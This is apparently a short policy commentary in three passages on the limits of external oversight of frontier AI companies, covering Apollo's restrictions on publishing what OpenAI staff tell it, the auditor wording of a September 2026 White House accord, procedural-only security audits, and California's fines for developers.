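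Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction would matter more in a security review than in a study of models, because much of the useful information about weight security, such as which rules staff routinely ignore, comes out in conversation. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to attest to something. Zvi thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September.

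The White House Accord of September 2026 may not lead to outside testing of how well companies protect their model weights. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company could apparently satisfy that wording by bringing in outsiders to study its models, without letting anyone test the security of its weights.

Even a security audit may cover less than readers expect. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an outside review about once a year, but Stelling and colleagues note that it would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that two people had approved every request for access without checking whether a thief could bypass the approval step.

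The law has a similar limit. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates the framework it has published, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a developer that promised only "appropriate" security would be hard to fine even if its weights were stolen.
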